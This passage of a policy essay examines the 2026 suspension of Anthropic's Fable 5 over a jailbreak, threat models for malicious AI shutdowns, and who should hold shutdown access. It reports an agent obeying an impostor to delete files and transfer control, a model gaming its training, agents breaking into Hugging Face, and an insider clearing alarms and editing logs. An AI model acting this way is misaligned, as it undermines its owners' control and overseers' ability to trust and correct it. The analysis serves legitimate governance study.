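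Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on how much the flaw mattered. According to Kahn, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, examined the flaw and found it easy to use, but judged that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She and dozens of other specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". CyberScoop quotes their view that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The government may have had evidence that they lacked. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a secondhand summary of other reporting, says a White House official stated that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". No assessment has been published, so outsiders cannot check that claim.

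According to the same summary, Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model. Sacks could fairly call that a refusal, though Anthropic could fairly object that it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's 12 June statement doesn't mention an earlier request to fix or withdraw Fable, so it doesn't rebut Sacks on this point.

There is a reasonable case for stopping the export before such a dispute is settled and judging the technical merits later. The export lawyer Loveless presents this as the conservative course in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Once a foreign attacker has a working exploit, no later ruling can take it back. That argument is strongest for a short suspension followed by a prompt review, but Lutnick's letter had no end date.

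The two sides also had no shared measure of severity. Anthropic acknowledged that governments lack an agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and has proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others can find it

The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first two, if Anthropic's tests are right. It would score higher on the others, since it took only three words and the press soon printed them. An official worried about ease of use and a company focused on added capability could therefore both describe the same flaw accurately. Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so firms are helping to write a standard that would be used to judge their own models.

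### What users lost

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but that is the number who could have used it, not the number who did. The harm is hard to measure because the published accounts contain no count of interrupted projects, late security fixes or attacks that a defender would otherwise have stopped.

The disruption was probably limited because Fable had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Customers could also return to Anthropic's older models. The same order against a model the hospital network had used for two years would have stopped triage notes, rosters and security alerts on a Friday evening.

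Cyber-defenders had more to lose, but if other models could do the same work as Fable, as the argument that the flaw was minor holds, defenders could use those models too. The case that the cutoff harmed them is stronger for Mythos, which Anthropic considers better than anything else available. Approved American organisations went without it for two weeks, and partners elsewhere for longer.

The order gave customers outside the United States a concrete example of a risk they already worried about. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) argues that if an American security decision can cut off allied institutions overnight, relying on American models is a strategic weakness. It also warns that such orders could push other countries to build their own models, though few have the chips, energy and skilled staff to do so. Its argument is about future dependence, and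 it doesn't document harm to any foreign hospital or agency in June. But foreign customers had even less recourse than American ones, because they had no contract with the Commerce Department and no representative in Congress to question Kessler.

### How the models came back

The government first relaxed the restrictions on 26 June, when it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The letter quoted by Tech Policy Press listed them in an annex and also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic had shut down access completely because it couldn't sort users by nationality, but now it only had to know which organisation a user belonged to. An order written that way on 12 June could have spared some defenders the interruption, although it wouldn't have helped the much larger number of people who used Fable.

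The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those services to restore it. The licence requirement had ended, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on Mythos access for its other American and international partners.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, so users got back a slightly less useful model, with little gain in safety if the flaw was minor.

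Perez reasonably sees value in this process, because officials restored access in stages and tied it to evidence, which almost no current law on stopping AI provides for. But nobody had set out beforehand what Anthropic would have to prove, who would judge it or how long a decision could take. The two sides worked out the conditions while the models were off and Anthropic was losing customers every day.

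The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's list goes beyond a repair to include earlier government access to future models, faster sharing of information about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued older work, and the company presents the rest as its own proposals. It isn't known whether officials demanded any of it as a condition of restoring access. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Yet ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that, as Perez points out, expressly declined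 to authorise mandatory preclearance of new models.

Anthropic accepts government intervention in principle, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Rozenshtein likewise concludes that Congress has to set standards and a defined process if the government intends to switch models on and off. Members of Congress have since introduced bills on the subject.

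### The suspicion of retaliation

The June order came three months into a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. On 3 March Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using the company's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's insistence on contractual limits on how the government could use its models, and to its public statements about them. Hegseth celebrated the export order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude the company. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and CyberScoop found that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and patching flaws.

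Other facts suggest the order was not revenge. It came from a different department and followed a real report from a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success. New Kerala reports that Sacks rejected speculation linking the order to earlier events. He also said publicly that he wanted Fable back on the market, and it was back within three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, a request that Perez says OpenAI followed under protest. Unlike that request, the order to Anthropic was backed by criminal penalties.

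Courts have disagreed about the March designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of them. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other 2–1. It found no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, and said Hegseth's decision resulted from the failed contract negotiations.

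The two laws differ, which explains part of the split. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the first concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers "any person" who might manipulate it. The appeals court therefore didn't require malice. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence it accepted included an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and that people could die as a result. The court agreed with the government that a supplier's influence over a model can be dangerous even if the supplier means no harm.

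The court also held that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before a designation, but treated this as harmless error. A court could do the same if a company challenged an urgent shutdown order on similar grounds.

None of this proves that the June order was an abuse of power. The California ruling concerned another department's decision under another law, and the appeals court's ruling doesn't clear the Commerce Department either. The suspicion is hard to settle because Lutnick gave no reasons, so his letter could have come from an honest official alarmed by Amazon's report or a vindictive one looking for a pretext.

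The litigation is unfinished. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case concerns the March designation, so even a win for Anthropic would leave the legality of the June shutdown untested.

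## What could a malicious actor do with shutdown access?

Someone with shutdown access to the hospital network's model could stop the triage notes and the sorting of security alerts when it would do the most damage. They could also cut off a single hospital, or demand money to leave the service on. How they got access largely determines how soon somebody else can take it away.

An outsider might steal an administrator's credentials. An insider at the developer or the cloud company could use their own access, and a recently dismissed one may still know a colleague's password. An impostor without access could send a fake order that a person or machine with access accepts as real. A vendor might disable its product to win a commercial dispute or to keep a customer away from a competitor. A government could order a company to cut off political opponents or another country, and employees who refused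 might face prosecution.

A shutdown by someone who stole access is clearly illegitimate once someone discovers it. Shutdowns by vendors and governments are harder to judge because they often have lawful reasons to cut people off, such as unpaid bills or sanctions. Outsiders may see the shutdown but never learn the motive, as with the export order of June 2026.

### Sudden loss of service

In early 2010 more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or kept honking. The dealership that sold the cars had fitted them with a device for blocking the ignition remotely if the buyer fell behind on payments. Carlton (2010), in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, reports that police arrested a 20-year-old former employee and charged him with breach of computer security, alleging that he had used a former colleague's password.

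The dealership had closed the man's own account when it laid him off, according to a report quoted by the security writer Schneier (2010) in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*. Through the colleague's account, he could allegedly see all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device. He first looked up particular names, then worked through the list alphabetically. None of the reports mentions a limit on how many cars one account could disable.

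The dealership assumed the first complaints were about mechanical trouble. According to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010), the problem ended only when the dealership reset its passwords. Drivers missed work, lost pay and had to call tow trucks, but the reports mention no injuries. A manager at the dealership thought the man had seen it as a harmless prank, so the man may have intended much less disruption than he caused.

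A malicious shutdown of the hospital's model would probably look like an ordinary outage at first. Staff would check their own network and then the developer's status page. If the developer's engineers also assumed a fault, they might restart the service without closing the account used to shut it down, and the intruder could shut it down again.

### Disabling defenders before an attack

An attacker can also use a shutdown to weaken the people who would respond to a worse attack. The best-documented precedent is the attack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat, on 24 February 2022. It began about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

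Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that intruders got in through a badly configured remote-access system and reached the part of the network that staff used to manage it. From there they sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to large numbers of home modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect, and most of the modems dropped off the network within about 45 minutes. The company found no sign that the attackers had touched the satellite itself.

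The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that the hack knocked 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline and that thousands never worked again. As Viasat began to respond, the attackers flooded the network with requests so that customers could not reconnect. When the company blocked those requests, the attackers focused on particular terminals. Viasat's security chief declined to say where those terminals were, but earlier reports placed most of them in Ukraine.

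Accounts of the damage conflict. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*, a press release from May 2022, quotes Viasat as saying tens of thousands of terminals "cannot be repaired", but Viasat's own report says a factory reset would fully restore them. The accounts probably differ because replacing a modem was often quicker than resetting it. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems by the end of March. The network was fully stable within several days, but a customer waiting for a new modem could be offline for weeks.

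The UK, the US and the EU blamed the attack on Russia, which has generally denied carrying out offensive cyber operations. The British government believes the Ukrainian military was the main target. The Norwegian foreign ministry's *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022) reproduces the EU's declaration that the attack facilitated the invasion. How much it helped is less certain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but later said the military had used the modems mainly as a backup.

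The attack also affected people with no part in the war. Operators in Germany lost their remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines could still generate power. Viasat's security chief said the company hadn't known a large wind farm depended on its service. An AI developer could be equally unaware that a hospital relies on its model, especially if the hospital uses the model through another vendor's software.

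Many cyber-defenders now use AI, so an attacker might shut down a model before breaking into the networks it helps protect. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's "security team and agents" detected and stopped them, according to a company statement that Perez quotes. If an intruder had first shut down the model behind those defensive agents, the staff would have had to find and contain the attack alone. The hospital is more vulnerable than Hugging Face because it may have no security specialists on duty at night.

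### Denying service to chosen users

A malicious actor with shutdown access could cut off only selected users. This is easier to overlook than a full shutdown, since everyone else still has service. It also lets the actor punish one person without angering other customers.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. But Microsoft acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official from its services and declined to tell Politico what that meant or how it had happened.

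Both accounts could be true if the court kept its service while the prosecutor lost his. It is still unclear who disabled the account and whether Microsoft, the court or both decided to do so. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a European open-source alternative. The dispute therefore affected the whole court's software plans, even though only one official had reportedly been cut off.

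Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, shows how access can be denied selectively by place. Two reported incidents in Ukraine in September 2022 are easy to confuse. In the first, Ukrainian sea drones were heading for Russian warships at Sevastopol, in Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage there. Musk replied that coverage had never been active in the area and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction, which would make the incident a refusal to provide service rather than a shutdown.

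The second case, if the reporting is accurate, was a true shutdown. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region, which Ukraine was trying to retake. At least 100 terminals went offline. Soldiers lost communications, and a Ukrainian military official told Reuters that an attempt to surround a Russian position had stalled. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. In March 2025 Musk had written that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, whatever he thought of the policy.

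According to Reuters, Musk worried that Ukrainian advances would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. If so, he may have acted from fear rather than malice. The soldiers would have lost their connection whatever his motive, and they had no way to contest his decision during the battle.

An AI developer with detailed account records could likewise cut off a court, a newspaper or the hospitals of one country.

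### Lockouts by a vendor

In spring 2022, an independent workshop, SPS, finished maintenance on the first of eleven Impuls trains run by Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator in Poland. SPS had won the contract by bidding about $750,000 less than the manufacturer, Newag. When its mechanics reassembled the train, the on-board computer showed that everything was ready, but the train would not move. Other trains then failed in the same way. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) says that the operator at one point lacked its six longest trains, so it cut the timetable and passengers rode in shorter, crowded trains.

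SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who reported finding code that would immobilise a train after ten days or more at certain workshops, most of which belonged to Newag's competitors. Other code locked a train after someone replaced a component, and some generated a false report of compressor failure from a set date. The researchers found undocumented functions in 24 of the 29 trains they examined. Newag had attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", but the 20,000 pages of maintenance instructions did not mention one.

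In wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*, Newag denies programming its trains to stop. It says that an audit it commissioned from an expert at a research institution found no such mechanisms, and that it had told the authorities about suspected unauthorised changes to the software before the researchers went public.

Both sides had an interest in the result, since a competitor of Newag paid the researchers and Newag paid for the audit. The evidence for a software lock is still strong, because the trains ran again after the researchers changed settings in the computer's memory, and trains at several operators had the same problem. The evidence about who wrote the code and why is weaker.

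The dispute now involves government agencies, the courts and parliament. The Polish Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* describes a March 2024 audit of a regional government's contract for 17 Newag trains. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) reports that the competition authority also opened an inquiry. Newag has sued SPS and individual researchers for more than 6.4 million zloty in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk. It has also asked parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, a member who repeated the allegations, so that it can take her to court.

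A hospital would struggle to prove a similar lockout of an AI triage tool. Dragon Sector could take a computer out of a train, copy its memory and compare the copy with the memory of other computers, but the hospital has no access to the developer's servers. If the tool became unreliable whenever the hospital connected a competitor's software, the vendor could blame an incompatibility. Investigators might also have to consider whether they could afford a lawsuit.

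### Power from a threat alone

Someone with shutdown access can gain just by threatening to use it. Suppose a shutdown would cost the hospital network $10 million, and its managers think there is a one-in-five chance that a blackmailer will carry it out. Their expected loss if they refuse is $2 million, so a demand for $1 million may look worth paying. That calculation leaves out the risk that paying will invite another demand. It also counts only money, and the managers may fear a death in the emergency department more than a financial loss.

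A successful threat to shut down the system does the holder little harm and leaves little evidence. Carrying it out would expose the holder, prompt an investigation and push customers towards other suppliers. If the victim gives in, the service never stops and a regulator may have no incident to examine. Records of past shutdowns therefore don't show how often people have used shutdown power as leverage.

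In February 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine's access to Starlink if the country did not agree to a minerals deal. Musk called the report false. The following month he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned the service off, though he then promised never to do so. Poland was paying for many of the terminals, and its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied that it would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Starlink stayed on, but doubt about the service was enough to affect a government's plans.

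Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a similar threat between countries in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In one scenario, governments slow rivals' AI development by threatening to sabotage it, and the paper suggests that the threat alone might be enough. Barnett and Scher doubt this would be stable, because each country would have to see what the others were building and be able to disrupt it. Their scenario concerns AI under development, but both conditions could be easier to meet for AI already in use. If a company in one country supplied AI to another country's hospitals, its government would know roughly who depended on the service and could order the company to stop it.

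A threat to shut down the system is most credible from an actor that nobody can quickly remove or replace, usually a government or a dominant supplier. A thief who reveals that he has an administrator's password, by contrast, gives the developer a reason to change every password, and he may lose access before the deadline he set. A small vendor that threatens one hospital may lose its other customers.

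### Orders from impostors

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes a two-week test of AI agents that had email and chat accounts and could change files on their own machines. In one case, a researcher posed as an agent's owner. The agent recognised the deception in an existing conversation but accepted the impostor in a new one. It then followed instructions to shut down, delete its stored files and give the impostor administrative control. The researchers were looking for failures, so the case shows that such deception can work, but not how often.

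The agent's obedience would have been desirable if the order had come from its real owner. But if agents always had to obey requests to stop, anyone who could make a convincing request could stop them. As a compromise, an agent could pause at anyone's request but delete files or transfer control only for a verified owner. That might suit an agent drafting someone's shopping list, but for a tool that sorts a hospital's security alerts, the pause itself could be what an attacker wanted.

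Railways have the same weakness. *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (Notes from Poland, 2023) links to a report that people had used radio signals to cause major disruption on the Polish network that August. A police officer was among those detained. *Hacking Trains* (Schneier, 2025) discusses the radio link between the locomotive and a device at the rear of trains in the United States. This link can carry a command to apply the rear brakes. The system dates from the 1980s and has no authentication. The receiver can detect transmission errors using a checksum, a number calculated from the message, but can't use it to verify who sent the message.

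A stop order for an AI system that society depends on has to include proof of who sent it. The usual method is a digital signature. The sender uses a secret key to produce a code from the message, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered the message or signed it with a different key. The signed order should also include the time, a unique number and the exact action requested, so that nobody can reuse an old order or turn a request to suspend one account into a full shutdown.

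A valid signature proves only that someone used the key. Authentication would not have stopped either attack, because the intruder in Austin allegedly had a working password and Viasat's modems received their commands from the network's real management system. A second check through a separate channel would help, as would threshold control, which requires several holders to agree. But both take time, and a holder who has lost a key during an emergency might be unable to stop a system that is doing harm.

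An impostor could also deceive employees with a fake order, copying the urgency of the real order to Anthropic and demanding secrecy so that they would be afraid to ask questions. A company can reduce the risk by agreeing beforehand which officials may send an order and calling them back on a number it already has. This confirms who sent the order, but a real official could still have a bad motive.

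### Blocking a stop or restarting without permission

Some malicious actors would want a system to keep running. An intruder who had taken over the hospital's scheduling agent and was using it to copy patient records could remove the technicians' shutdown access before they noticed. The hospital would still have the authority to stop the agent but no longer the technical means.

Attackers have targeted industrial shutdown systems for a similar reason. In 2017 intruders installed malicious software, later called Triton, on the controllers that were supposed to shut down a refinery in Saudi Arabia if conditions became dangerous. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian research institute, alleging that he and others had designed the software to keep the safety system from working. Instead, it caused a fault that led the controllers to shut the plant down twice. If the software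 had worked as intended, the operators might not have discovered that the safety system was disabled until an emergency.

A malicious employee at OpenAI, for example, could block a stop more simply, by falsely clearing an alarm that would otherwise require staff to pause the agents. If the same person could also edit the logs, the company might never learn that there had been a real warning.

A malicious restart would put a dangerous system back into use before anyone had repaired it. For example, someone who restored Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 without the new filter would have made the jailbreak possible again. The risk is greatest when staff don't know about the restart, because they may have stopped watching a system they believe is off.

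The Newag dispute shows that it can be hard to say who may authorise a restart. Dragon Sector made a tool that removed the locks, and workshops used it to get trains running again with their operators' support. According to Spider's Web, Newag argues in court that outsiders who interfere with the code could endanger passengers. Dragon Sector had also found that a sequence of button presses in the cab could clear one of the locks. BadCyber says that after the press reported that a train was running again, trains received a software update that removed this option. Whoever controls a system's updates may therefore be able to decide whether anyone else can restart it.

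### How well the comparisons fit

These precedents are evidence about how people obtain and use remote control over things that others depend on. None of them involves the malicious shutdown of a large hosted AI model, and some parts of them apply to that case better than others.

| Precedent | What carries over to a hosted model | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Austin cars | One account could disable many customers, and staff mistook the cause for a fault | Drivers could silence the horns by disconnecting the battery, but a hospital cannot touch the developer's servers |
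| Viasat modems | Attackers used genuine commands and harmed users whom the supplier did not know about | Many customers needed new equipment |
| Newag trains | The supplier controlled the software and disputed the cause | Independent researchers could examine the computers |
| Court email | A foreign government's sanctions can reach one named user | Losing an email account also means losing an address and stored messages |
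| Starlink | One company could cut coverage in a chosen area | Ukraine had few comparable satellite services to turn to |

The largest difference in AI's favour is that service would be easier to restore than it was for Viasat. If an intruder only closes accounts or stops servers, the developer can reopen the accounts or restart the servers without sending anything to its customers. The outage might last minutes or hours, while some of Viasat's customers waited weeks. Deleting the model's weights would be worse, but a developer with separate backups could still restore them. Even a short outage could be enough for an attacker who timed it to coincide with another intrusion.

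AI also makes it easier to partly deny someone service without being noticed. A provider could send one customer's requests to a weaker model, slow down the answers or make the model refuse more often. This would be harder to notice than a car that won't start or an email account that has stopped working. A hospital that uses the model to write triage notes would still receive them, and its nurses might blame their own wording for the mistakes.

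Opponents of compulsory shutdown mechanisms argue that building them would give attackers new opportunities. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article, compares them to an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access system the following year. The article acknowledges that the risks differ, because the chip put private messages at risk, while an AI shutdown mechanism would threaten the availability of a service. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* also warns of new dangers to critical infrastructure.

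The comparison is weaker for hosted models because their developers can already switch them off. A legal duty to keep that ability would add little exposure. Giving a government agency a new remote connection, or requiring every company to install the same mechanism, would add more. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that increase the number of people or systems able to order a stop.

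### Could users switch to another model?

A sceptic could reply that a malicious shutdown of one model would do limited harm because users can switch to another. Ukraine couldn't easily replace Starlink, but developers can switch many programs to another AI provider with a small code change. Anthropic's customers could still use its older models when the government cut off Fable and Mythos. Competition also weakens threats, since a hospital with a working alternative has less reason to pay a blackmailer.

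This argument works well for note-taking and other work that can wait. It is weaker where a hospital has connected one model to its records and alarms, because staff would have to test a replacement before trusting it with patients. Switching also requires a fallback in place before the shutdown begins, and an attacker can choose a night when few people are available to start the fallback. If Anthropic is right about Mythos, some cyber-defenders may find no equal substitute.

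How much it helps to switch suppliers also depends on who ordered the shutdown. A thief with one developer's password can't stop a competitor's model, and a vendor can disable only its own products. A government may have power over several suppliers at once. A hospital in Warsaw with accounts at three American developers could keep working if it lost any one of them, but the US government could send the same shutdown order to all three.

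## Which institutions, if any, should hold shutdown access?

The case for limiting shutdown access to a few trustworthy institutions rests on three premises:

1. A wrongful shutdown of a socially embedded AI system can do grave harm.
2. Every extra holder who can act alone adds another way for a wrongful shutdown to happen.
3. Some institutions are less likely than others to misuse the power or lose control of it.

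If all three premises are true, it seems to follow that only institutions of that kind should have shutdown access. Critics can dispute any of the premises, or accept all three and still reject the conclusion.

### Objections to the argument

Premise 1, that a wrongful shutdown can do grave harm, is weak when users can easily switch to another model or do the work by hand, as with note-taking. But even a temporary shutdown can do lasting damage. Perez notes that after the US government halted deepwater drilling in 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71% and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A court blocked the government's first order, but that didn't prevent the losses.

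Premise 2, that more holders mean more risk, applies only to people who can stop the whole service alone. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance per year of wrongly stopping the hospital's model, whether through malice, a stolen password or a mistake. If those chances are independent, at least one wrongful shutdown would happen in about 10% of years with ten holders, and in about 39% with fifty. A hospital that can disconnect only itself adds almost no risk for anyone else. The premise also fails if several holders have to agree before a shutdown.

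Adam Thierer, a technology policy researcher at the R Street Institute think tank, doubts premise 3, that some institutions are safer holders than others, when the institution is a government. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a government-mandated kill switch over any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". The article describes a 2010 proposal to give the federal government an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies, which failed partly because critics feared that it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. The second concern applies to any restriction on who holds shutdown access, because the fewer holders there are, the more an attacker gains by compromising one.

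A more damaging objection is that restricting access makes it more likely that a dangerous system won't be stopped. This objection holds even if all three premises are true, because they concern only wrongful shutdowns. If only one institution can stop a dangerous system, stopping it depends on that institution noticing the danger, understanding it and being willing to act. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, gives the example of a developer that notices a serious problem in another company's system. The developer could take hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut the system down.

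The last two columns give the expected harm per year under a simple model of the trade-off between the two errors. The model assumes, as before, that each holder has a 1% chance per year of stopping the system wrongly. It also assumes that a real emergency occurs in one year out of twenty, and that each holder has a one-in-five chance of failing to act in it. A wrongful shutdown counts as 100 units of harm, and these figures are all invented.

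| Holders able to act alone | If failure to stop is equally harmful | If failure to stop is ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

A single holder fails to stop the system in a fifth of emergencies, while three holders all fail in fewer than one in a hundred. If failing to stop the system and shutting it down wrongly are equally harmful, a single holder is best. If failure to stop is ten times as harmful, three holders are best and one is by far the worst. The argument for restricting access therefore also assumes that failures to stop are rare or mild enough to justify the extra risk. That may be true of a model that drafts triage notes, but it is harder to defend for one that can break into other companies' networks.

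The model assumes that each holder's failure is independent of the others'. In practice, people often fail to act for the same reason.

### The escalator at Davis station

Many people could have helped the man who died after falling on a Boston-area escalator in February 2026. He fell at Davis station shortly before five in the morning. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before a passer-by called 911, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. Two people had pulled at him briefly and moved on, according to a newspaper report cited by Perez. None of the passers-by pressed the marked stop button beside them, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5.21.

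If 12 people had each independently had an even chance of pressing the button, the chance of nobody pressing it would have been about 1 in 4,000. More likely, the same problem stopped all the riders. Those who pulled at the man were willing to help, so indifference can't be the whole explanation. They may not have known that the button was there or that they were allowed to use it. In a study of filmed public conflicts that Perez also cites, at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten. Davis station was therefore unusual, but it shows that wide access doesn't guarantee that anybody acts.

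On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead of her hit the emergency stop, and she escaped with a hand injury. After the death, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) quotes the authority's statement that "any member of the public can stop an escalator". Riders had the same access to the buttons in both accidents, so access does not explain the different outcomes. The campaign may have made the difference, or it may have been that another rider was standing a few steps away when the woman fell.

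Wide access also makes misuse more likely. One British rail company counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. When anyone can press a button, it may be impossible to find out who pressed it.

Older railways gave the power to stop a train to certain staff, a compromise between giving it to everyone and giving it to one person. To stop a train before it reached an obstruction, staff placed small explosive charges on the rail that went off under its wheels. Under an 1898 rule book that Perez examined, engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen all had to carry these charges on duty, and a driver who heard one had to stop. All of them were employees with equipment and instructions. An AI developer could give shutdown access to a dozen engineers on a rota, and make one of them responsible for acting on each shift. If every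 employee had access, they could all assume that somebody else was dealing with the alarm, as happened at Davis station.

### Five tests of trustworthiness

"Trustworthy" is too vague to decide who should hold the power, unless people can check it. Five qualities matter, and each suggests a test:

- **Competence.** The holder can tell a dangerous fault from a harmless one and knows which services depend on the system. Simulated incidents, including false alarms, would test this.
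- **Security.** Outsiders and disloyal staff can't use the holder's credentials or send orders in its name. Hired attackers can try.
- **Independence.** Nobody who would gain from a shutdown, or from the system staying on, can reward or dismiss the person who decides. Contracts, budgets and rules on appointment would show whether this is so.
- **Accountability.** The holder records its reasons, somebody else can review them, and abuse carries a penalty.
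- **Availability.** A person with the power to act answers at any hour. An unannounced call at three in the morning would test that.

An institution can be available in an emergency and still misunderstand what is happening. In 2014, the control room at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, had staff on duty and working alarms. The staff took the alarms for a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes, and a toxic gas release killed four workers. Staying ready is also hard, because people become less alert when they watch a system that almost never needs them. Any holder of shutdown access therefore needs regular drills, however well qualified it is.

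The table gives a rough judgement of six candidates. It leaves out security because security depends more on how an institution protects its credentials than on what kind of institution it is.

| Candidate | Strongest on | Weakest on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Competence, availability | Independence |
| Executive agency | Availability | Independence from the government of the day |
| Independent regulator | Independence from politicians | Competence, until it has its own experts and evidence |
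| Court | Independence, accountability | Availability, technical competence |
| International body | Independence from any one government | Accountability, availability |
| No central holder | Having no single target to capture | Accountability |

### The developer

No rule can realistically deny shutdown access to the developer of a hosted model, because the developer has to be able to stop the model in order to run it. The main question is whether anyone else should be able to overrule the developer, by ordering a shutdown or forbidding one.

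People who would leave the decision with developers argue that these companies know their systems best and have to compete for customers. Thierer accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems. But he told Reason that a federal requirement would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" that companies would meet but not exceed, "as opposed to competing on safety".

Competition of that kind works only if customers can see which developer is safer. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back some of one model's training in February, after finding that the model was gaming its training. It also disclosed that it had frozen part of its training work in April. Perez notes that the company disclosed neither decision at the time. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop its own work voluntarily. But a hospital choosing a supplier that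 spring couldn't have rewarded Anthropic for its caution, or penalised a competitor that had found the same problem and carried on.

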